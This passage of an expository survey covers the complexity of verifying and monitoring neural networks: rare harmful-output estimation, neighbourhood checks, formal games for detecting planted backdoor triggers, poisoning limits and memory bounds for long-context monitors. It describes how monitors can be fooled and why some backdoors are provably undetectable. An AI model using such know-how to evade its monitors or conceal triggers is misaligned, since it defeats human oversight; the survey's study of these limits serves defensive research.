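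Each estimation method could use only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 runs. With so few, random sampling would usually find no examples, and by the 3/p rule this would only show that the probability is below about one in 22,000. Wu and Hilton compared two alternatives:

- **Importance sampling** draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the difference. If an input is 1,000 times as likely as before, it counts as only a thousandth of an example. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which show how changes to the input affect the rare token's score, to find such inputs.
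- **Activation extrapolation** uses the network's internal values to estimate the probability of outputs it hasn't yet produced. The best version splits the internal values from each run into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different runs. This turns 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. Its basic weakness is that it has to find inputs that cause the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output, but treating the outputs as random gives a sensible estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

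This weakness also appears in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the same methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which no one would know in a real application.

Parulekar and Liu also propose a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, could be nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the method keeps the internal values that come closest to producing the rare token and makes varied copies of them. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it did better than activation extrapolation on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. Activation extrapolation did better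 when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu stress that their method doesn't certify safety, partly because the internal values it generates might not correspond to any real text.

Angell and colleagues study larger models and a different source of randomness. They fix a harmful request and estimate how often the model's random answers will be harmful. This rate is often low but not zero. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

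To estimate these probabilities with fewer runs, Angell and colleagues change the model's internal values to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this altered model and correct the estimate for the change. They report that this takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Their comparison used 10,000 direct samples per request, so it can't confirm estimates for much rarer answers. The estimates are also not upper bounds. If the altered model almost never produces some type of harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate may be too low without any sign of a problem.

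Other methods also focus on random answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a random walk through possible answers to estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling can reach. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses the model's internal values to choose which partly written answers get more samples.

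The clearest evidence that reading the weights can be more efficient than sampling comes from networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. They start with the averages, correlations and more complex statistics of the inputs, and calculate how each layer changes them. For networks with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, they prove that this method can match sampling's accuracy with about n times less computation when the required accuracy is high enough. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but they also tested the method on ReLU networks.

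With 256 units per layer, the method needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times less for four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating rare events. It estimated probabilities of around one in 500,000 with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs.

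These results apply to random weights and Gaussian inputs, and the accuracy guarantee is an average over networks, so it can't certify any particular one. Wu and colleagues expect that extending the method to trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, that would let a white-box method match the accuracy of sampling in the same running time. It also conjectures that finding this explanation would take at most a constant factor longer than training the network, but neither conjecture has a proof.

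## Can a check on one input cost less than running the model?

A monitor has a smaller task than the verifiers described so far, because it checks only one input and the model's output for it. If the safety property is a limit on the output, this point check takes one forward pass and a comparison with the limit. For instance, checking that a steering command lies between −30 and 30 degrees takes two comparisons. The system has to run its model anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

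A check that rejects unsafe inputs before the model runs saves the forward pass on those inputs. Such a check is easy to build if, say, the model fails only when one sensor reads above 100, but not for every model. Suppose the model and the check are both circuits, fixed arrangements of logic gates that each operate once per input, and the model outputs 1 exactly when the input is unsafe. A check that is always right then computes the same function as the model. By the standard hierarchy theorem for circuit size, some functions have a circuit of a given size but none less than a tenth as large. The proof is a counting argument, since there are too few small circuits to compute every function that larger ones can. Some models therefore have no perfect check less than a tenth of their size, however much work goes into designing it. This bound needs no unproved assumption, but the proof doesn't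 identify any such model.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under a cryptographic assumption that for some language models, no filter substantially faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, even if the filter is allowed a few mistakes. The model in their proof is contrived, and the filter has no access to its weights. The theorem does not cover monitors that read the model's internal values or use as much computation as the model.

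### When the output does not reveal the harm

Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build when anyone can easily see whether an output is harmful. Their example of a harder case is a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs, where the harm comes from someone following the plan.

The amount of computation a point check needs depends on what the output is. Suppose a model writes a computer program, and the property is that the program never deletes a file. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops, which implies that no algorithm can decide this property for every program. A monitor could run the program in an isolated copy of the system for a million steps, but this covers only those steps and the inputs it tried. If the output is a ReLU network, such as a new controller for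 a machine, a point check on the first model requires an all-inputs check on the second, which is coNP-complete.

Sometimes the monitor lacks information that no amount of computation can replace. A dose of a drug may be safe for one patient and fatal for another, so a monitor that receives only the dose can't classify both cases correctly.

Designers can avoid these difficulties by checking a stricter property that is visible in the output. For example, the monitor could reject every program that contains any command for deleting files or running other programs. This check takes one pass over the text but also rejects many harmless programs.

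### Neighbourhood checks are as hard as the general problem

A neighbourhood check, which covers only inputs close to the one that arrived, is no easier in the worst case than an all-inputs check. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) contains a lemma showing that finding the worst change to an input within a box is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves that the neighbourhood check is coNP-complete, as is general verification.

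*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) gives a direct proof by turning a 3-SAT formula into a classifier. The input has ½ in every position, and its neighbourhood extends ½ in each direction, so it contains every input with values between 0 and 1. A value above ½ stands for "true" and any other value for "false". The classifier labels the centre 0. It labels any other input 1 if the assignment it represents satisfies the formula, and 0 otherwise. The label is therefore the same throughout the neighbourhood exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

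A continuous network can't jump from "false" to "true" at ½. Marro and Lombardi get round this by assuming that inputs have limited precision, as they do on a computer. If μ is the smallest possible step between two numbers, then

(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ)) / μ

is 0 for z ≤ 0 and 1 for every larger z that can occur. Their result holds whether we measure the distance by the largest change to any number, by the sum of the changes or by ordinary Euclidean distance.

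The system has to run the check again for every input. If a service receives a million queries a day and each check takes one second of processor time, the checks alone keep about 12 processors busy.

Could a long computation before deployment make all the later checks fast? In the worst case it probably can't, because the formula can be part of the input instead of the weights. With ten variables, there are 960 possible clauses that contain three different variables. Take a network with one input for each clause, set to 1 if the clause is in the formula and 0 if it isn't, and ten further inputs for the variables, all set to ½. The neighbourhood extends ¼ in each direction. The network first passes every input through

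2 ReLU(x − ¼) − 2 ReLU(x − ¾),

which is 0 up to ¼, rises to 1 at ¾ and stays there. A variable can then take any value from 0 to 1 within the neighbourhood, while each clause input stays at exactly 0 or 1. The rest of the network tests whether the variables satisfy the clauses that are present. This one network covers every formula with ten variables, and each formula becomes a different neighbourhood check.

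We can build such a network for any number of variables. If a precomputed table of polynomial length always made the checks take polynomial time, every problem in NP would have polynomial-size circuits. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Lipschitz certificates avoid this bound by sometimes failing to certify a safe input, and randomized smoothing avoids it by certifying a different classifier.

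### Attacking each input to test it

Marro and Lombardi also describe a monitor that checks the neighbourhood of each input by attacking it as it arrives. The monitor searches for the nearest input with a different label, and flags the original if the two are within some distance r. This protects against an attacker who has already altered the input by up to r. If the alteration changed the label, the clean input lies within r of the altered one and has a different label, so a monitor that searches exactly will flag the altered input.

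To fool the monitor, an attacker who can make larger changes must find a misclassified input whose whole neighbourhood gets the same wrong label. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is complete for the class one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, so in the worst case fooling the monitor is harder than running it, unless the hierarchy collapses. However, they expect the attack to be easy in practice if the attacker can make changes much larger than r.

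Training a robust network is harder than checking one input. Finding weights that keep a network's label stable around a single given input is also complete for the class above NP. The trainer must find weights that withstand every change to the input, whereas the monitor has the weights and only has to search for one change that alters the label.

Exact searches take too long for most networks, so the monitor may have to use a quicker attack that isn't guaranteed to find the nearest counterexample. Marro and Lombardi measured the resulting error on about 2,200 images from each of two standard collections, using small networks of 2,000 to 80,000 weights. The best result from seven quick methods overestimated the distance to the nearest counterexample by 2% to 5% on average. The error was predictable enough to correct for, though without any guarantee. These averages exclude the 12% to 16%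 of cases in which the exact solver could not confirm the true distance. The experiment used ordinary test images, so it doesn't show how the quick methods would perform on inputs designed to fool them.

### A game for detecting planted triggers

Neighbourhood checks protect against an attacker who alters the input, but not against a supplier who has planted a backdoor in the model. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that studying the model alone may not reveal the backdoor. A monitor has an advantage because it receives the trigger when someone tries to use the backdoor.

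Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when this advantage is enough. They consider functions that output 0 or 1 and define a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a function f from a known class, and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at the trigger, but the probability that it differs from f on a random input must be at most ε.
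4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f and a random input, or f* and the trigger. The defender must work out which.

The defender can read the whole function and run it on other inputs. Guessing wins half the time. The class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that almost always wins, even against an attacker who knows it.

The game would be hopeless for the defender if the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could choose f to output 1 at the trigger and f* to output 1 at some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would see a function that outputs 1 at a random input, together with an unrelated input on which the function almost certainly outputs 0. Drawing the trigger after the attacker has chosen f prevents this.

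### Detection by learning

Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a defender with unlimited computing power, the best strategy's probability of failure grows in proportion to dε until the strategy does no better than guessing. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible combination of outputs.

In the proof, the attacker picks d inputs for which every combination of outputs is possible, makes them equally likely and chooses their outputs at random. Flipping the output at one input gives a combination that was just as likely to be chosen, so the defender cannot tell whether an output was flipped. The flipped input has probability 1/d, so the attacker can do this whenever ε is at least 1/d.

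If ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can use the following strategy:

1. Run the function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs.
2. Use these examples to predict the output for the input that arrived.
3. Repeat both steps many times with new random inputs, and take a majority vote.
4. Reject the input if the vote differs from the function's actual output.

Since f and f* rarely differ, most samples of this size contain no input on which they do. The prediction therefore shows what f would output, even if the defender has been given f*. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof gives a failure rate of about 1.5%. For large networks, this works only if triggers are much rarer, because the VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, the guarantee is useful only if f and f* differ on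 far fewer than one input in a billion.

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. But a defender can replace it with any efficient learning algorithm, one that takes polynomial time to find a close approximation to any function in the class from random examples. Christiano and colleagues conclude that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough. For a failure rate of 1%, their proof uses 922 votes. The learning doesn't depend on the input being checked, so the defender could do it before deployment. Each check would then require 922 evaluations of the learned functions.

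The converse doesn't hold in general. One counterexample is a class of random functions that nobody can learn efficiently. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f* to choose. The proof assumes that every program can consult the same random function. The same separation is conjectured for ordinary programs but has not been proved.

### A detector for decision trees

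Decision trees give a more natural example in which detection takes less computation than learning. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, and the value of each bit determines which bit it reads next, until it reaches a leaf that contains the output. Christiano and colleagues prove that when all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to check how many bits the tree read and reject the input if the number is unusually high. This takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

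If the trees have 1,000 leaves, the defender can reject any input that needs 20 or more questions and rarely raise a false alarm. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in f and one at depth b in f*. The two paths together fix at most a + b bits, and f and f* differ on every input that has those bits, which is at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs. If ε is one in a trillion, a + b must be at least 40. The trigger was chosen at random after f, so a is below 20 about 99.9% of the time. In those cases b is at least 21, and the defender rejects the trigger.

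This detector doesn't run the tree on any other inputs, because it uses the way the tree computed its answer. A similar detector for logical formulas would flag inputs that give some gate a rare combination of signals. Christiano and colleagues report a counterexample found by Thomas Read. His formula has a single trigger, but every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula first might expose the trigger, but they don't have a general method for doing this.

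We don't know of a comparably simple detector for neural networks, and practical methods are less successful. *TimeGuard* (2026) reports tests of three existing detectors on time-series forecasting models. On one dataset, the detectors made the total running time about 4 to 111 times as long and distinguished triggers from ordinary inputs about as well as chance.

### When no efficient detector exists

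Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits are a rich enough class of functions that no efficient detector works for them. Even with the complete circuit and the trigger, no polynomial-time defender wins noticeably more than half the time. A defender with unlimited computing power would win easily, because f and f* differ on only one input. A program can therefore contain information that no one can efficiently extract.

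ReLU networks can simulate logic gates, so the result also applies to the class of all networks of polynomial size. The result doesn't show that triggers in ordinary trained networks are undetectable. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce a construction like theirs, though it could make a network hard to understand in less formal ways. A defender who knew more about how the attacker made the function could find the trigger. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient detection is possible for circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs. Under a different cryptographic assumption, such circuits are too complex to learn efficiently.

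The attacker in this game chooses the function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies a weaker attacker, who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. If training on these examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, then the training procedure is an efficient way to learn the rule that defines them. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and obtain a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it by poisoning the data.

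Once the defender has this copy, checking a new input takes one evaluation. But the defender must first collect enough examples of triggers, which may be difficult if triggers are rare. Kaneko's theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights, control the randomness used in training or optimize the training inputs. It is therefore compatible with the impossibility result of Christiano and colleagues.

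### Finding related passages in a long text

The computation a monitor needs to check a long text also depends on how many parts of the text it has to compare. A text of 100,000 tokens has about five billion pairs of tokens. If a harmful request is split between two distant passages, or two statements contradict each other, neither part may look suspicious alone. Can a monitor find the right pair without trying nearly all of them?

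Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, prove that if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true, no algorithm can always find the least similar pair among n documents in n^(2−ε) steps, for any ε > 0. They represent each document by the keywords it contains, and the result holds even if the number of keywords grows only in proportion to log n. Finding the most similar pair is just as hard when there are somewhat more keywords. Both problems remain as hard when the algorithm only has to find a pair that is within a fixed factor of the best.

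The main idea is to turn a satisfiability problem into a search for two documents with no keyword in common. Take a formula with 40 variables and split them into two groups of 20. Each group has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible assignments. For each one, write a document that contains keyword j if the assignment fails to make clause j true by itself. Two documents from different groups have no keyword in common exactly when their assignments together satisfy every clause. (Giving each group one extra keyword of its own excludes pairs from the same group.)

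For n variables, each group has about 2^(n/2) documents. If we could find the pair among N documents in N^1.9 steps, we could solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95n) ≈ 1.93^n steps, which SETH rules out.

In this theorem, n is the number of passages, not the number of tokens. If we divide 100,000 tokens into passages of 100 tokens, we get 1,000 passages and only about 500,000 pairs. The hard cases have many very short passages, so the work still grows almost with the square of the text's length. For a single text of 100,000 tokens, even five billion simple comparisons would take a computer only seconds. The bound describes how the work grows with length, and a text ten times as long takes nearly a hundred times as much.

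The model's architecture determines whether this monitor needs more computation than the model itself. Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers compare tokens in pairs and so take time quadratic in the length of the text. Alman and Yu prove that a single attention unit, with simple networks before and after it, can decide whether any pair is more or less similar than a given threshold. A transformer can therefore do this search without increasing the order of its running time. Monitors designed to be faster, such as those that replace attention with a nearly linear-time method, must miss some pairs or raise false alarms on long enough texts.

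The quadratic lower bound doesn't affect monitors that search for a fixed list of phrases or judge each passage separately, because their work grows only linearly with the length of the text. A monitor that compares each new passage with everything before it does linear work at each step, which adds up to quadratic work over a whole conversation. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) implies that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The monitor also has to keep the earlier passages, or enough information about them, in memory.

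If the harm depends on a combination of three passages, the same argument with three groups of variables gives a nearly cubic bound. A text with 100,000 very short passages has about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ triples. For long enough texts, checking all of them must take more work in the worst case than a forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers.

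## How much memory does verification need?

A program can reuse memory but not time, so a problem that takes extremely long to solve may still need little memory. Checking a feedforward ReLU network on all possible inputs is such a problem. Verifying a model that reads texts of unlimited length can take far more memory, and a monitor that processes each token only once may have to store much of the text.

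### Trying activation patterns one at a time

Suppose a network has 60 ReLU units and its output must stay below a limit. A verifier can use a 60-bit counter to go through the activation patterns and, for each one, solve a linear program that looks for an unsafe output. If there is a solution, the verifier answers "unsafe" and stops. Otherwise, it erases the linear program and adds 1 to the counter. If no pattern gives a solution, the network is safe.

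The counter fits in 8 bytes, but the verifier may have to solve 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, linear programs, which would take over 36,000 years at a million per second. The rest of the memory holds the network and one linear program. For the small digit network, that program has about 200,000 coefficients, which take up 1.6 megabytes at 8 bytes each. Exact arithmetic needs longer numbers, but their length stays polynomial, so the check needs only polynomial memory. The same is true of every problem in NP, because a program can try all the possible evidence one piece at a time.

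Faster methods may need more memory. The algorithm that lists linear regions layer by layer stores every region it finds, up to 10¹² for a network with three inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units.

Nobody has proved that this check needs much memory beyond what holds the network itself. A few counters might be enough, each just long enough to point to any place in the network's description. That would be a great surprise, though, because it would imply that P equals NP. The check is NP-complete, and a program with so little memory has only polynomially many possible memory contents, so it must finish in polynomial time or repeat itself forever.

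### Low-precision networks

Computers round numbers, and many deployed networks use as few as 4 to 8 bits per number to save computation. A proof about exact real numbers doesn't cover such a network. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) mentions attacks by Jia and Rinard that succeeded against the floating-point version of a network after a verifier had proved the exact real-number version robust.

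Whether rounding makes verification harder depends on how one states the problem. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of safety property. Linear properties consist of linear inequalities, while bit-level properties can refer to single bits, as in "the last bit of the first output equals the last bit of the second". The paper also distinguishes two ways of specifying the network. Its weights may already have the reduced number of bits, or they may be exact fractions, with a separate number giving the width, which is the number of bits the hardware will use.

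| Network | Linear property | Bit-level property |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions, no rounding | NP-complete | – |
| Weights already rounded | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width stated separately, fixed-point numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width stated separately, floating-point numbers with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width stated separately, any floating-point numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

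NEXPTIME is a larger version of NP in which the evidence may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It contains PSPACE and lies inside EXPSPACE.

The PSPACE-hardness in the table comes from Henzinger and colleagues. Their proof starts from logical statements that mix "for every" and "there is", such as:

for every a and every b, there is a c that is true exactly when a and b are equal.

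Deciding whether such statements are true is PSPACE-complete. The statement covers four cases for a and b, so the proof uses 4-bit numbers, with one bit per case. The string 0011 gives the value of a in each case, and 0101 gives the value of b. The network always outputs these two strings, along with a third string determined by its input. The bit-level property compares the three strings in all four cases at once. The third string 1001 satisfies the property because a and b are equal in the first and last cases, so the statement is true.

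With 20 "for every" variables there are 2²⁰ cases, so each number is about a million bits wide. But writing down that width, 1,048,576, takes only 21 binary digits. The problem is so hard because the verifier receives a short description of a problem about very long numbers. If the weights already have the stated width, the description of the network is as long as its numbers, and the problem is in NP because one can guess an input, run the network once and inspect the bits.

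Henzinger and colleagues concluded that the extra difficulty comes from the low-precision network, because solving bit-level formulas without a network is only NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues replied that it comes from the richer properties. The construction shows that each explanation is partly right. Its network consists of separate pieces that never interact, so all the logic is in the property, but the network produces the long regular strings that a short bit-level formula can't. The proof needs numbers with exponentially many bits, so low precision is not the cause. For 8-bit weights and linear properties, verification is NP-complete, as it is without rounding.

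Polynomial memory is enough for fixed-point numbers because a verifier can add them the way people add long numbers on paper, one column at a time from the right. It stores only the carries, the activation pattern and its position. Floating-point numbers may need more memory because the verifier must align them before adding. If their exponents differ by a million, it may have to store a million bits. Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether this makes the problem harder than PSPACE.

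In practice, verification is difficult for other reasons. Henzinger and colleagues tested a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and 6-bit numbers. Their verifier solved all 99 cases in which an attacker could change each pixel by 1, but only 56% of cases when the limit was 4. Without a step that identifies units that can't switch, the share it solved over all the limits they tried fell from 81% to 23%.

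### State space models

A feedforward network has a fixed number of inputs, but a language model can take text of any length, so the number of possible texts is unlimited. Verifying the model means determining whether any of these texts makes it give an unsafe output.

A state space model reads one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state. Each layer multiplies its part of the state by a matrix and adds a vector that depends on the new token. In a gated model, the matrix depends on the token too. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, obtain these results:

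| Restriction | Gated model | Same matrix for every token |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact numbers) | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Width grows with the logarithm of the text's length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Constant width | PSPACE-complete | In PSPACE |
| Width stated as a binary number | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE |
| Text length limited, limit counted in full | NP-complete | NP-complete |
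| Text length limited, limit stated as a binary number | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The proof of undecidability uses Minsky machines, which are simple programs that can add 1 to either of two counters, subtract 1 from it, or test whether it is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever reaches its final state. For each program, Alsmann and Lange build a state space model that reads a list of steps, keeps both counters in its hidden state, and gives the unsafe output only if every step was legal and the last one reaches the final state. A counterexample to safety is therefore a record of a run that reaches the final state. The counters grow by at most 1 per token, so 20 bits per counter are enough for a text of a million tokens. The problem therefore stays undecidable even when the bit width grows only logarithmically with the length of the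 text.

With a constant width, the hidden state has only finitely many possible values, so the same state must occur twice in a long enough text. Cutting out everything between the two occurrences doesn't change the output. Alsmann and Lange use this to limit how long a counterexample needs to be. For two layers with ten 8-bit numbers each, which makes 160 bits, they show that if a counterexample exists, there is one with at most 2³²⁰ tokens. A verifier that could guess correctly would guess one token at a time and store only the current state and a 320-bit token count.

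Real computers can't guess, but Walter Savitch proved that a search can replace the guesses if it can use the square of the memory. To check whether the model can get from state A to state B in 2³²⁰ tokens, the search tries every possible halfway state M. For each one, it checks whether the model can get from A to M in half as many tokens, then reuses the same memory to check M to B. It divides each half in the same way, down to single tokens. The search has 320 levels and stores three states at each, which takes about 19 kilobytes, but it can take more than 2^51,000 steps. Another verifier could mark each state it reaches in a table and never visit a state twice. It would need only about 2¹⁶⁰ visits, but its table would have 2¹⁶⁰ bits.

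Verifying gated models is PSPACE-hard even when each number has only 6 bits. The proof turns statements about sequences, such as "A holds until B happens", into models. To track "until", the model must multiply its old state by a value that depends on the new token. A model that uses the same matrix for every token can't do this directly, so the lower bounds for such models are weaker.

### Transformers without a length limit

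A transformer's attention layers let each position in the text look up information at other positions. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that verification is undecidable for transformers, both with exact arithmetic and when the number of bits per value grows logarithmically with the text's length. In the proof, the text lists the tiles of a triangular pattern row by row, and attention is used to check that each tile fits its neighbours. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a valid pattern exists.

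Their attention uses only the positions with the highest score, whereas ordinary transformers use softmax, which gives every position some weight. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) reports a 2026 result by Sälzer and others that extends undecidability to softmax when precision has no fixed limit, even if the model has no information about positions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) also uses a model that doesn't round its attention scores. Deployed models do round, so these results don't apply to them directly.

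With fixed precision, verification becomes decidable but remains hard. Sälzer and colleagues show that it is in NEXPTIME if the information about positions repeats with a fixed period, and NEXPTIME-hard if that information can take any form. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that verification is EXPSPACE-complete for another type of attention, even if the weights are integers with a fixed number of bits. In their model, each position copies information only from the other position with the highest score. If several positions tie, the layer takes either the leftmost or the rightmost. The model has no other information about positions, except that a layer can restrict the search to earlier or later ones.

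The hardness comes from the ability to count. Consider texts of the form

0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 a # ... # 1111 b #.

At each "#", attention finds the most recent earlier "#", and a few ReLU units check that the number has gone up by 1. Two more checks confirm that the text begins with 0000 and ends with 1111. The shortest text that passes has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. A transformer for 20-bit numbers is only slightly larger, but the shortest text that passes its checks has about 23 million symbols.

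Bergsträßer and colleagues then let the count restart at zero, and each full count forms one row of a table. For each block, the transformer can look up the most recent block with the same number, which is directly above it in the table, and so check that each row follows correctly from the row before. If the numbers have N bits, a row has 2^N blocks, enough to describe the memory of a computer with 2^N cells. The whole text is then a record of a computation, and finding out whether a counterexample exists means finding out whether a program with exponentially many memory cells ever finishes.

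A counterexample can have more symbols than the memory has bits. With N = 10, each row describes a memory of 1,024 bits. A program that counts through every value of this memory before it stops takes more than 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, and the text needs a row for each step. The shortest counterexample therefore has over 10³⁰⁸ symbols. In general, the shortest counterexample can have length 2^(2^N), although the transformer's size is only polynomial in N. A verifier can avoid storing such a text by translating the transformer into an exponentially long formula about sequences and checking the formula in exponential memory.

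The two fixed-precision results differ because of the attention. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties by taking the leftmost, a block can no longer find the most recent match. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the problem is then in NEXPTIME. They don't extend their lower bound to fixed-precision softmax attention. Their attention can express everything such a softmax model can, but a softmax model might need many more units to do the same counting. So nobody has yet proved EXPSPACE-hardness for the attention that most language models use.

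### Why this bound needs no assumption

EXPSPACE-hardness gives an unconditional bound because of the space hierarchy theorem, which states that more memory lets computers solve more problems.

To prove this for polynomial and exponential memory, we build a program D that no program with polynomial memory can match. D receives the code of a program Q, followed by any number of blank symbols. D sets aside 2^n memory cells, where n is the length of the whole input, then runs Q on the same input and gives the opposite answer. If Q runs out of cells, D answers "no". If Q runs for more steps than there are possible memory contents, it must be in a loop, so D stops it and also answers "no".

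Suppose a program Q with polynomial memory always gave the same answers as D. We could add enough blanks to Q's code to make 2^n larger than the memory Q needs. D would then finish running Q and give the opposite answer, which is a contradiction. So D uses exponential memory to solve a problem that no program can solve with polynomial memory.

A verifier that needed only polynomial memory for the transformers of Bergsträßer and colleagues would let us solve every problem in EXPSPACE, including D's, with polynomial memory. No such verifier exists, whether or not P equals NP. The memory a verifier needs must grow at least like 2^(n^c) for some constant c > 0, where n is the size of the transformer. The constant depends on how much the proof enlarges a problem when turning it into a transformer. If a problem of size m became a transformer of size m³, for instance, c would be about ⅓.

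The same bound applies to time on a single processor. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that the time is doubly exponential, but that needs an assumption. The NEXPTIME-hardness result of Sälzer and colleagues also rules out polynomial time without an assumption, because NEXPTIME is larger than NP by another hierarchy theorem. It doesn't rule out polynomial memory, because nobody has proved that NEXPTIME is larger than PSPACE.

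### What a context limit changes

Deployed language models accept only texts up to some maximum length, which removes both the undecidability and the need for exponential memory. With a limit of 100,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, any text fits in about 1.7 million bits, or 0.2 megabytes. A verifier can run the model on each text in turn and reuse the memory, so it needs little more memory than the model itself, but it has to try about 10^500,000 texts.

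Sälzer and colleagues prove that verification with a length limit is NP-complete if the limit's value counts towards the size of the problem, so that a limit of 100,000 adds 100,000. If only its number of digits counts, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. The value is the better measure for comparing a check with a forward pass, because a forward pass over 100,000 tokens takes at least 100,000 steps.

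A counterexample with 10³⁰⁸ symbols is therefore no threat to a deployed model, since nobody could enter it. The EXPSPACE bound matters for proving that a model is safe for texts of every length. Such a proof stays valid when someone raises the limit on input length.

### A monitor that reads each token once

A monitor has to check only one text, but it may not be able to reread it. If it can't, its memory must contain everything about the earlier tokens that could matter later.

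Suppose a monitor must tell, after each token, whether that token has appeared before, and there are 100,000 possible tokens. The tokens that have appeared so far can form any of 2^100,000 sets. If the monitor has fewer than 100,000 bits of memory, it has fewer than 2^100,000 possible memory contents, so two different sets must leave it with the same contents. Some token belongs to only one of these sets. If that token comes next, the monitor gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. The monitor therefore needs at least 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. That is enough, because it can keep one bit for each token and set it when the token appears.

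By this proof, a monitor needs 100,000 bits even if it does unlimited computation on each token. A monitor that is allowed some mistakes still needs a lot of memory. To show this, Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, use a standard theorem about a game called INDEX. Alice has a string of n bits and sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at a position that Alice didn't know. Even if Bob may be wrong a third of the time, the message must have a length proportional to n. The monitor's memory serves as the message. Alice feeds the monitor the tokens that correspond to the 1s in her string, and Bob then feeds it the token he wants to know about. With a 10% chance of error, calculating the information in the message gives a bound of about 53,000 bits.

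The bound for single tokens stops growing once the text is longer than the vocabulary, but the bound for longer passages keeps growing beyond that point. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹⁰ possible pairs. If a monitor divides a text into pairs and must recognise any repetition, its memory has to distinguish every set of pairs it may have seen. After 100,000 different pairs, it needs about 1.8 million bits, or 226 kilobytes, and this requirement grows roughly in proportion to the text's length. A state space model has a hidden state of fixed size, so it can't do this task reliably on long texts.

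### The stored attention state

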